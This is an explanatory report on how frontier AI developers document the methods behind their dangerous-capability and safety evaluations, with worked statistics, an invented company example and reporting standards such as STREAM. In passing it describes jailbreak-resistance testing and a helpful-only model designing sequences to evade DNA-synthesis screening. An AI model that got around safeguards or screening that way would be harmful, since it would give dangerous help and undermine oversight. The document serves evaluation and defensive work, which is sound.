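# How AI developers report the methods of their safety evaluations

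## What is a safety evaluation report, and what makes its methods transparent?

A safety evaluation report is a document in which an AI developer publishes the results of safety tests on its models and the conclusions it draws from them. Most of these developers are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind whose models are among the most capable of their time. They test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-protected network, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. A report's methods are transparent when a reader can find out what the developer tested and how, and can follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusions.

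Developers write these reports about their own products and run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, with outside testers supplementing them. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, so they depend on the developer's description of them.

### The documents and the decisions behind them

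The most common kind of evaluation report is the system card, which some companies call a model card. A developer publishes it when releasing a model or model family, to justify the release and the safeguards around the model. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers the version with stricter safeguards to everyone and the one with looser safeguards to vetted users, because of the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

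The decision can also concern use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The finding obliged OpenAI to encrypt its internal copies of the model and monitor the model's use of tools. OpenAI had announced the finding before the launch in *Path to Astra* and promised more detail on its testing in the card.

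Developers do not always publish a card when they release a model. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google had still not published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming".

A risk report appears on a schedule instead of with a product, and it covers a developer's models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's models and practices as of July 15, 2026. Its section on misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended to build in, sets out an argument in eight numbered claims, gives the evidence for each, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws attention to one of the models covered, known only as Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for internal use, so a card that accompanies a release would not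 have described it.

Both kinds of report are supposed to address questions set by a third document, the safety framework, which is a policy in which a developer commits to testing for certain capabilities and to acting if they appear. The framework itself contains no test results. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the core of any such policy as identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing the protection in advance.

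### From the 2019 model card to the risk report

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the earliest formats for documenting a model, including its evaluation, and explains why it fits today's models poorly. Mitchell and colleagues designed it for traditional machine learning. The template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests or risk assessments, and it does not require developers to link each capability to a specific benchmark, prompt and scoring method.

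Companies began using the card for a new purpose after they adopted safety frameworks, in which they promise to act when a model reaches a given level of capability. They needed somewhere to state whether a new model had reached that level, and the card already existed. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google DeepMind published its own on May 17, 2024, and had updated it to version 3.1 by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety* page.

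The periodic risk report is newer. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) assessed risk as of early summer 2025, and the company issued full reports in February and August 2026. Google now puts summaries in its model cards and full results in separate safety reports.

These documents can change after publication, so anyone who cites a result also needs to give the version's date. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after issuing it in June. It fixed mislabelled figures and changed the setting at which it said the model had performed best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort". OpenAI revised some of Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the original runs.

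### What the tests are

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Anthropic uses one called the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of virology questions that include images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, while human experts averaged 0.221. The experts' average is the baseline, which readers need in order to interpret the model's score.

In a red-teaming exercise, people try any route they like to get dangerous help or bad behaviour out of a model, then judge what they obtained. Anthropic had specialists develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, a reader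 needs to know who the raters were and how many took part.

A human uplift study measures how much a model improves what people can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, cites a definition that compares the model with existing tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial. The comparison group separates such a study from other exercises with human participants. For example, Anthropic had five teams, each with a PhD biologist and a specialist in using language models, plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Their answers are informative, but they are opinions, because no team tried the task without the model.

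Elicitation is everything a developer does to draw out a model's best performance, including the choice of prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts. It matters partly because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that can't answer it. For several of its biology tests, Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

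Finally, a threshold is a level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards under a safety framework. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the rare experts whose skill is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

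Deciding whether a model meets a threshold takes judgement as well as test scores. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, but these scores are not enough to determine whether the model meets the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic calls that question hard to answer with full confidence and applies the CB-1 protections as a precaution. Readers sometimes cannot tell what results would have changed the judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's November model fell short of CB-2 but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

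A developer can use a low test score to "rule out" a capability, meaning to show that the model lacks it, only if a model with the capability would almost certainly have scored higher. A high score "rules in" the capability only if a model without it would almost certainly have scored lower. Many tests can do only one of these. For example, a low score on an elementary biology quiz could rule out expertise, but a perfect score would not establish it.

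Some tests provide weak evidence whether the score is high or low. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, far from the level that Anthropic had set for even low concern. But Anthropic, which plans to drop the test, warns that the automatic grading may reject valid designs, which makes a low score less reassuring, and may accept designs that would not work in a laboratory, which makes a high score less alarming.

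### One invented test, from questions to release

Suppose a company called Northway has promised extra safeguards for any model that could guide a person with basic training through making a known pathogen. Its advisers believe that beginners mostly fail at troubleshooting, because they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong. Northway hires virologists to write 150 questions, each describing a failed procedure and asking for the cause. A second group answers them without seeing the key, and the company discards 30 on which the groups disagree. Twenty more virologists, with internet access, then answer the remaining 120 questions and average 40 percent.

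Before it tests the model, Northway writes down a rule. If the model scores clearly below the experts, the company will treat the capability as ruled out and release the model with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise it will run an uplift study first. Its engineers take a helpful-only version, give it a search tool and run each question once. The model gets 37 of the 120 questions right, or 31 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 39 percent, so its upper end is just below the experts' 40 percent. Northway declares the capability ruled out and releases the model.

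But the experts' average of 40 is also an estimate. If the individual experts' scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of twenty experts has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the model's score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.7² + 4.2²), or about 5 points. The 95 percent interval for the 9-point gap then runs from just below zero to 19. The model's score is therefore no longer "clearly below" the experts' average, and by its own rule Northway should have run the uplift study.

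There is also the question of how a dangerous model would have scored. Say a reader starts with a 30 percent suspicion that the model has the capability. Suppose a capable model would land below the line only 5 percent of the time, and an incapable one 90 percent of the time. After the result, the suspicion falls to about 2 percent:

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.02

If one attempt per question elicits so little that even a capable model would score below the line half the time, the same 31 percent score still leaves about a 19 percent chance that the model is capable. Northway could truthfully report in either case that its model scored 31 percent against an expert average of 40. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs the number of attempts and some evidence of how the model would have scored with more effort.

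### A good test, a well-described test and a checked test

Northway's test may be good or bad regardless of how fully the company describes it. A test is good if its result depends on the capability that matters. If beginners really fail at obtaining materials and not at troubleshooting, Northway has measured the wrong thing, and a complete account of its method would only make the mistake easier to find. McCaslin and colleagues make the same distinction for their own standard, which grades the reporting and not the tests themselves. Anthropic's DNA-screening test is a weak test whose weaknesses the developer describes. It is harder to give an example of a strong test with a thin description, because an outsider has no way of recognising that the test is strong.

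A full description of an evaluation does not mean that anyone has checked the work. As McCaslin and colleagues note, even a very detailed report may not let others replicate a result, since the developer may have used private versions of the model or private test questions. An outsider therefore needs access, either to run tests on the model or to examine the company's reasoning, and these two kinds of check can reveal different faults. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the reasoning in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. An outside review is therefore not the same as an endorsement, and a statement in a system card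 that an outside group "reviewed" something is of little use without the group's verdict.

METR worked partly from material that Anthropic has not published. Developers disclose some details privately, to an evaluator or a regulator, because publishing them would help an attacker or a competitor. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers show hazardous details of biological tests to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. From such a statement, called an attestation, the public learns that someone has looked at the details, but it still cannot follow the reasoning and has to trust the body's competence and independence. When a regulator receives the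 details and publishes nothing, the public does not have an attestation either.

### Length is not detail

Several of the 2026 reports are very long. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has 212 numbered pages. Tests against the catastrophic-risk thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy take up pages 14 to 44. General capabilities such as coding and office work take up pages 166 to 205, and an assessment of the model's own welfare takes up another 27 pages. The misalignment section of the August risk report starts on page 17 and continues past page 80. OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page, so it has no page count to compare.

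Developers do not always use the space in their reports to describe the methods behind their safety conclusions. The final pages of the Fable 5.1 system card list the websites that Anthropic blocked for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard academic questions. This detail is useful, but it concerns a test of general ability. For the automated virology tests, which are relevant to weapons, Anthropic gives the scores and cut-offs and refers readers to earlier system cards for the full description. Dhar and colleagues, who reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, say that scattering information in this way makes results harder to understand, because readers must piece the evidence together themselves.

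Developers can explain important parts of their methods briefly. The rubrics for the expert red-teaming take up less than a page of the Fable 5.1 card, but readers could not interpret an uplift rating of 2 without them. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the general section on elicitation begins on page 18 and the next section begins on page 19. One page is enough to state which version of a model the developer tested, with what tools and over how many attempts.

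## How can an undisclosed choice of method change what a result seems to show?

A developer running a test has to decide how to phrase the questions, how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and which version to test. Some of these decisions change the score by more than the difference between one generation of models and the next. A reader who doesn't know about them will usually attribute the whole score to the model.

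Many of the documented cases date from 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published between April and June of that year and were among the most detailed then available. The paper picks one weakness in each report and explains how it could mislead a reader.

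### Question format

Their example from the o3 report is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer from a list. In that format, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggests that o3 was no better at this troubleshooting. SecureBio, the research organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored clearly higher.

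| | One correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| Human baseline | 40% | 22% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher. The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

OpenAI disclosed in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that it used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But OpenAI did not warn readers in the card that the format might fail to separate strong models. It gave a fuller explanation for another test, ProtocolQA, where it had turned 108 multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones to make them harder and more realistic.

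The human score depends on the format too. In the harder format, o3 scored 44 percent, twice as high as the experts. Someone who compared that score with the experts' 40 percent in the easier format would think that the model and the experts were about equal.

### Number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. It fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is therefore

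1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

On a set of such tasks, a developer that allows one attempt per task would report a score of about 20 percent. A developer that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds would report about 89 percent. Evaluators call these measures pass@1 and pass@10.

Another measure, consensus, uses the answer that the model gives most often. If the model chooses the right option 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong option 50 percent of the time, its most common answer over 32 attempts will nearly always be that wrong option, so the same model scores close to zero.

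Developers mix these measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one company that reported pass@12 for hacking challenges, often pass@1 for AI self-improvement, and a consensus of 32 for multiple-choice biology. A reader who assumed that every score came from single attempts might conclude that the model was much better at hacking than at AI research, even though part of the difference came from how the company scored repeated attempts.

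The average score with one attempt isn't enough to calculate the score with ten. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others scores 20 percent either way. The right number of attempts also depends on the threat. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can let the model keep trying, while a beginner with a faulty laboratory protocol may not discover the fault for weeks.

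When a test measures resistance to attack, allowing more attempts makes the model look worse. If a model had a 99 percent chance of withstanding each attack, independent of the others, it would withstand all of a hundred attacks only 37 percent of the time. The single-attempt figure would therefore greatly overstate its safety against a persistent attacker. In the 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI addresses this by plotting the model's success against the number of attempts an attacker gets. The test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts.

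### Google DeepMind's recalculated score

Google DeepMind substantially changed one of its published scores in 2025 by counting attempts differently. The test was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a human specialist several hours. A score of 0 matches the poor but working solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a good human solution. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first gave the model one attempt and reported about 0.15, then later recalculated the score with multiple attempts and reported about 0.72.

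The model card supports most of this account. The version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dated May 9 gives an average score of 0.73, and Google says in a note that it recalculated the score "using METR's methodology". The 0.15 no longer appears, and Google does not state how many attempts it allowed for the new score.

Google also left the surrounding text unchanged, so it still described the model as reaching roughly 10 to 30 percent of human expert performance on average, and as "still far from matching human performance". The text and the table are compatible if the text concerns a typical attempt and the table concerns the best of several. But someone who read only the table would think that the model came close to a good human solution.

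Google still concluded, even with the higher score in its table, that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. That may well have been correct. RE-Bench covers only some of the skills involved, and Google ran five of the benchmark's seven tasks because the other two need internet access. But the card does not give the score that would have raised an alert, so readers can't tell how much closer the correction brought the model to that score.

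### Elicitation

Elicitation includes the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test and lets it use tools. A model may fail because it lacks a necessary tool, stops too early or puts its answer in the wrong format. Real users can often fix such problems, so a reader who doesn't know the elicitation methods may mistake a poor set-up for a lack of ability.

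The AI Lab Watch post gives an example from a subset of RE-Bench. Anthropic scored its model Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had previously scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The difference between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The post assumes, without proof, that Anthropic's scores were lower because its elicitation was weaker.

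The post also describes some of Meta's cybersecurity tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. The author does not think Meta's model was dangerous, but the low scores were a bad reason to believe it was safe. The author calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they show how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

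Harnesses still made a large difference in 2026, at least on a test of general ability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. According to a quotation in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a score of 63 percent, which rose to 99 percent with a new adapter between the model and the test.

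Giving a model more tools can make a measurement less accurate. A model that can browse the web may find the answers to a published test and score well without having the skill being tested. OpenAI therefore reported o3's results on hacking challenges only for runs without browsing.

OpenAI also warned that o3's results were a lower bound on what the model could do. The warning is sensible, but readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI missed a small part of the model's ability or most of it. To judge that, they need results from more than one set-up.

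A footnote can be enough to show whether a choice of method affected a result. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex harness before the model's release in June 2026. A footnote in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also gives approximate scores without the harness: 54 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, 60 percent on a molecular biology test and 68 percent on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The World-Class Bio score is the same as in the main text, so readers can see that the harness made little or no difference on that test.

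### Safeguards and model version

SecureBio's report also shows why readers need to know which safeguards were active. In one task, similar to Anthropic's DNA-screening test, the model had to design genetic sequences that evade screening. A helpful-only version of Sol set a new record. On most attempts it found a known method of evading one commercial system, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused the task.

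SecureBio reported the results for both versions and stated that OpenAI had switched off its content filters for the assessment. If it had tested only the launch version, a reader might have concluded that Sol could not do the task. A reader who saw only the other version's result, without a label, might have concluded that any customer could get this help.

A refusal on one task is also weak evidence about the safeguards in general. After the limited release, SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards on a separate set of prompts. Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90 percent.

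McCaslin and colleagues point out that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than "helpful-only" versions without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. A developer that tests only the helpful-only version could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

A report can also rely on tests of an earlier version of the model. Google ran its full set of dangerous capability tests on the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the May version, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and marked the other areas "N/A", reasoning that the March results made it unlikely the new version would reach a threshold. The May version solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, up from 11 for the March version, and both solved 4 of 12 hard ones. Google labelled the versions clearly. Without the labels, a reader would assume Google had tested the May version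 in every area, including help with biological weapons.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can also affect the result. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio specifies that it tested the newer of two versions at the "xhigh" thinking setting.

Comparisons between reports have a similar problem, because developers revise their tests as well as their models. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its new safety scores with those in earlier cards, since policies, graders and datasets have changed. A reader who compared them could mistake a change in the grading for an improvement in safety.

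### Number of questions and their content

One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4 was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of the questions on a test of that size correctly. The usual approximation for the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 33) ≈ 0.16

The interval therefore runs from about 54 to 86 percent. A reader who saw only "70 percent" might conclude that this model was better than one that scored 60 percent, although the test is too small to establish that. With 330 questions, the margin would be about 5 points. Leaving out questions widens the margin. At a score of 50 percent, the margin is about 6 points on a test of 300 questions and about 10 points if the developer uses only 100 of them.

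Running the same 33 questions many times would average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the score would still depend on which questions were chosen, and another 33 might have been easier or harder. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in the o3 card. It calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and it warned that this can make the intervals too narrow when a test has few problems.

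Reed and colleagues had a different reason for choosing the Opus 4 test. Anthropic gave no example question and described the subject as biological weapons and the "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or whether a general summary would have earned full marks. Someone could take a high score as evidence of practical skill when the model had only recalled textbook facts, or dismiss it as trivia when the questions required planning.

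Developers have reasons to keep such questions private. The questions could help an attacker, and a future model might learn the answers if they appeared in its training data. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example creates much less risk of this than publishing the whole test, and that developers can black out sensitive details such as the name of a pathogen. OpenAI had published a redacted question of this kind in 2024.

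### Baseline

In the third case study, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. A reader could easily have taken the chart to show only a modest improvement from one version to the next. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

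One of these comparisons is unfair to the human experts, because the virology test required them to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch beside their chart. The expert scores also don't refute Google's conclusion that the model was below its threshold for biological weapons. Google based that conclusion on specialists' assessment of longer answers, which they judged did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. But the expert scores do rule out one argument for safety that a reader might otherwise have assumed, that the model knew less than a human specialist.

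Even when a developer provides a human baseline, the way it combines the experts' answers can change how a model seems to compare with them. OpenAI tested o3 and several other models on questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. All but one of the models in its chart beat 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of those tested, but none beat 80 percent, the experts' consensus score. OpenAI gave both baselines, but it could have truthfully reported only that most of these models beat most experts, or only that none beat the experts' consensus.

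## What should a report state so that outsiders can judge its evaluations?

A developer can describe most of its methodological choices in a sentence or two each, but it has to know which ones readers need. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists these in detail for one kind of test, benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues started with a checklist that one of them had used to analyse earlier reports, then revised it using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

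### The 28 criteria

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must describe |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker, type of weapon and capability of concern; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; an example question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; for open-ended tests, who or what graded the answers, how, and how well the grades agreed |
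| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to get around them; prompts, tools, attempts and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other set-ups |
| Baseline | 5 | The human experts' number, background, scores and working conditions, or a reason for having no experts and another point of comparison |
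| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast for the next few months; time spent considering the results; disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet only 20, because it can skip the six that apply to tests with graders and the two for tests without a human baseline.

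Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" part. For the expert baseline, the minimum is the number of experts and their qualifications. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited them and whether this could have biased the sample. A description earns half a point if it contains the whole minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the rest. Extra detail does not make up for a gap in the minimum, so a developer that explained its recruitment at length but left out the number of experts would get no points.

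Graders apply the criteria to each test separately, except the interpretation criteria, which they can apply once to the whole document. They count only what the document contains, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper, or for a method it described only in an earlier system card. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

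### One test described twice

Northway, the invented company whose model answered 31 percent of 120 virology questions correctly, could have described its test like this:

> We tested the model on a private set of virology questions. It scored 31 percent, compared with an expert baseline of 40 percent. We conclude that it poses no significant biological risk and are releasing it with our ordinary safeguards.

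The numbers are accurate. If the questions were multiple-choice, a strict grader would give half a point each for the model's score, the experts' score and the conclusion, or 1.5 points out of 20. Here is a fuller description of the same test:

> This test concerns people with basic laboratory training who try to make a known virus. Our advisers believe that such people mostly fail at troubleshooting. Each of the 120 questions describes a failed procedure and offers eight possible causes, one of them correct. Virologists wrote 150 questions, a second group answered them without the key, and we dropped 30 on which the groups disagreed. The appendix contains a typical question and answer, without the name of the virus. We tested the release model without its refusal training or content filters. It had a plain prompt, a search tool and one attempt per question, and it refused no questions. It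 scored 31 percent (95 percent confidence interval 23 to 39). We lacked time to try other set-ups. Twenty virologists with doctorates, whom we recruited through a professional society and paid by the hour, averaged 40 percent (35 to 45). They had eight hours and internet access but no AI tools. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score clearly below the experts' average would rule the capability out. After any other score, we would run an uplift study, and we would add safeguards if the model raised beginners' success rate by 20 points. We conclude that the capability is ruled out and are releasing the model with ordinary safeguards. The team had nine days to consider the result. One of its six members thought one attempt per question was too few, and the head of safety overruled her.

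With this version, a reader can work out that the 9-point gap is within the margin of error, so Northway broke its own rule. The reader also learns that someone on the team doubted the elicitation.

The second description would still earn most of the 20 points. It would lose some for omitting the exact prompt and a forecast, but none for its wrong conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues intend STREAM to grade only the reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. Grading the tests themselves would require agreement on how to interpret the evidence, and they think there is little so far.

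### Deciding in advance what would count

Some of the criteria require a developer to explain how it reached its decision, which is harder than reporting the number of questions. One requires it to state which scores would rule a capability in or out. The criteria come with an example answer, in which an imaginary developer treats a score below 60 percent, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. The questions are multiple-choice and much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the laboratory work. A score of 60 percent or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer would need to test further. For full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it chose the cut-off before or after running the test.

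A falsification condition applies to the overall conclusion. If a developer concludes that its model is below a risk threshold, it must state what combination of results would have put the model above it. In the model answer, the developer would have moved its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these had happened:

- The model beat the experts' average on two or more benchmarks.
- It raised novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
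- Red-teamers got past the safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.
- Internal testers found a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel wanted stronger safeguards.

The imaginary developer gave this list to the British and American government AI institutes before it ran the tests. This is called preregistration, and it is meant to stop a developer from changing its criteria after seeing the scores. The developer can still change its mind afterwards, but it should acknowledge that it did.

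Companies often prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole and may not be able to reduce their judgement to a formula like this. Reed and colleagues, who found no falsification conditions in the three 2025 reports they examined, suggest a looser version. A developer would publish an indicative list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expects, without promising to follow the list. This would largely answer Mowshowitz's question about what kind of number would have put Anthropic's November model over the CB-2 threshold.

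Two more criteria concern the people who interpret the results. The developer must indicate how long they had to do this before the release, and full credit requires a rough figure. McCaslin and colleagues included this criterion because some teams have had only hours or days. The developer must also disclose whether notable disagreements or uncertainties arose, and say so explicitly if there were none. In the model answer, three of eight team members dissent, an outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the company's leaders keep the risk rating but agree to retest the AI model sooner. Readers usually cannot check a statement that everyone agreed, though they can check a sample size against the published benchmark.

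### When the details are dangerous

STREAM gives developers two ways to leave out details that would help an attacker. The simpler one is to black out part of the text. STREAM's sample question about modifying a pathogen omits the pathogen's name and the steps of the answer but keeps the structure of the task and the approximate length of the missing passages. The developer also reports that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can therefore still tell what kind of work the test involves and whether the example is typical.

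If blacking out details would leave too little to judge, the developer can rely on an attestation from an independent body that has seen them. Graders then treat the missing details as published if the developer confirms in the report that it shared those specific details with the body. Developers can use the same procedure to protect commercial secrets, such as details of their elicitation methods.

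The usefulness of an attestation depends on what the outside body is willing to state. For elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues want the body to vouch that the work was rigorous, and Reed and colleagues want it to verify that the developer followed best practice. Readers would learn much less from a body that confirmed only that it had received a file.

### What other proposals add

STREAM has no criterion on how a developer chose an outside tester or what it paid them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make this central to their template in *Audit Cards*. They want a report to cover who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and how their work was reviewed. Evaluators should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout. If a contractor had run Northway's test, an audit card would state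 how much time the contractor had, whether it could switch off the safeguards, and who paid. The card would also list conditions under which the result expires, such as substantial further training of the model.

SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors work, has adopted similar rules for its own assessments. It discloses which model configurations it could use and whether it received funding, and it states publicly when its access was insufficient.

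In November 2025, Dhar and colleagues proposed EvalCards, short summaries of a single model's results that are meant to be easy to find wherever people obtain the model. An EvalCard lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, the capability and safety scores, and any outside risk assessments. They filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and entered "N.A" in every cell under safety evaluations and third-party assessment. A reader can see such a gap at once on an EvalCard but could easily miss it in a 200-page system card. However, Northway's whole test would take up one row, which is too little to judge it by. The most distinctive part of the proposal is a procedure for challenging a developer's claims, under which the developer would name a responsible team, publish deadlines for its replies and correct confirmed errors.

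Evaluation Cards have almost the same name but are software. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that forms evaluators must fill in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on. Their system, released in June 2026, instead gathers results that developers and others have already published, and it had collected them for more than 5,800 models. It flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, shows whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and marks scores that are not comparable. It can also trace a loosely labelled score to its source. For example, it traced a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" to a particular 500-question version of that benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

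The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the site, leaves a cell empty when a developer has not published a score, rather than estimating the score. The empty cells make omissions visible across many models, which a standard for single documents cannot do. However, the software works from published traces, and Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. The software would therefore not have revealed that Northway broke its rule unless the company had published the rule.

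The guidance from Canada's AI safety institute is broader and less detailed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute, applies to every kind of evaluator and test. It lists five things evaluators should share at minimum: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainties and limits, and any conflicts of interest. Its main addition is advice on who should receive which details. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need a full account of the weaknesses found.

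ISED also recommends keeping a large part of each test set private even when the questions are harmless, because developers may train later models on anything published. An independent body could hold the private questions and compare a model's scores on the private and published parts. A much higher score on the published questions would suggest that the model had seen them in training.

### The precedent from medicine

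McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised clinical trials, as a model for their standard. They also mention preregistration in the social sciences and a reproducibility checklist introduced in 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They say these fields benefited but give no figures for how much reporting improved.

A medical journal or a conference can enforce a checklist by rejecting any submission that ignores it, but an AI company publishes its own system card. The comparison with medicine also has limits when a company is dishonest. The paper cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about the drug Vioxx as failures that the AI industry should avoid. A company prepared to falsify its results could fill in every field of a checklist, so preventing such failures requires someone with access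 to the evidence.

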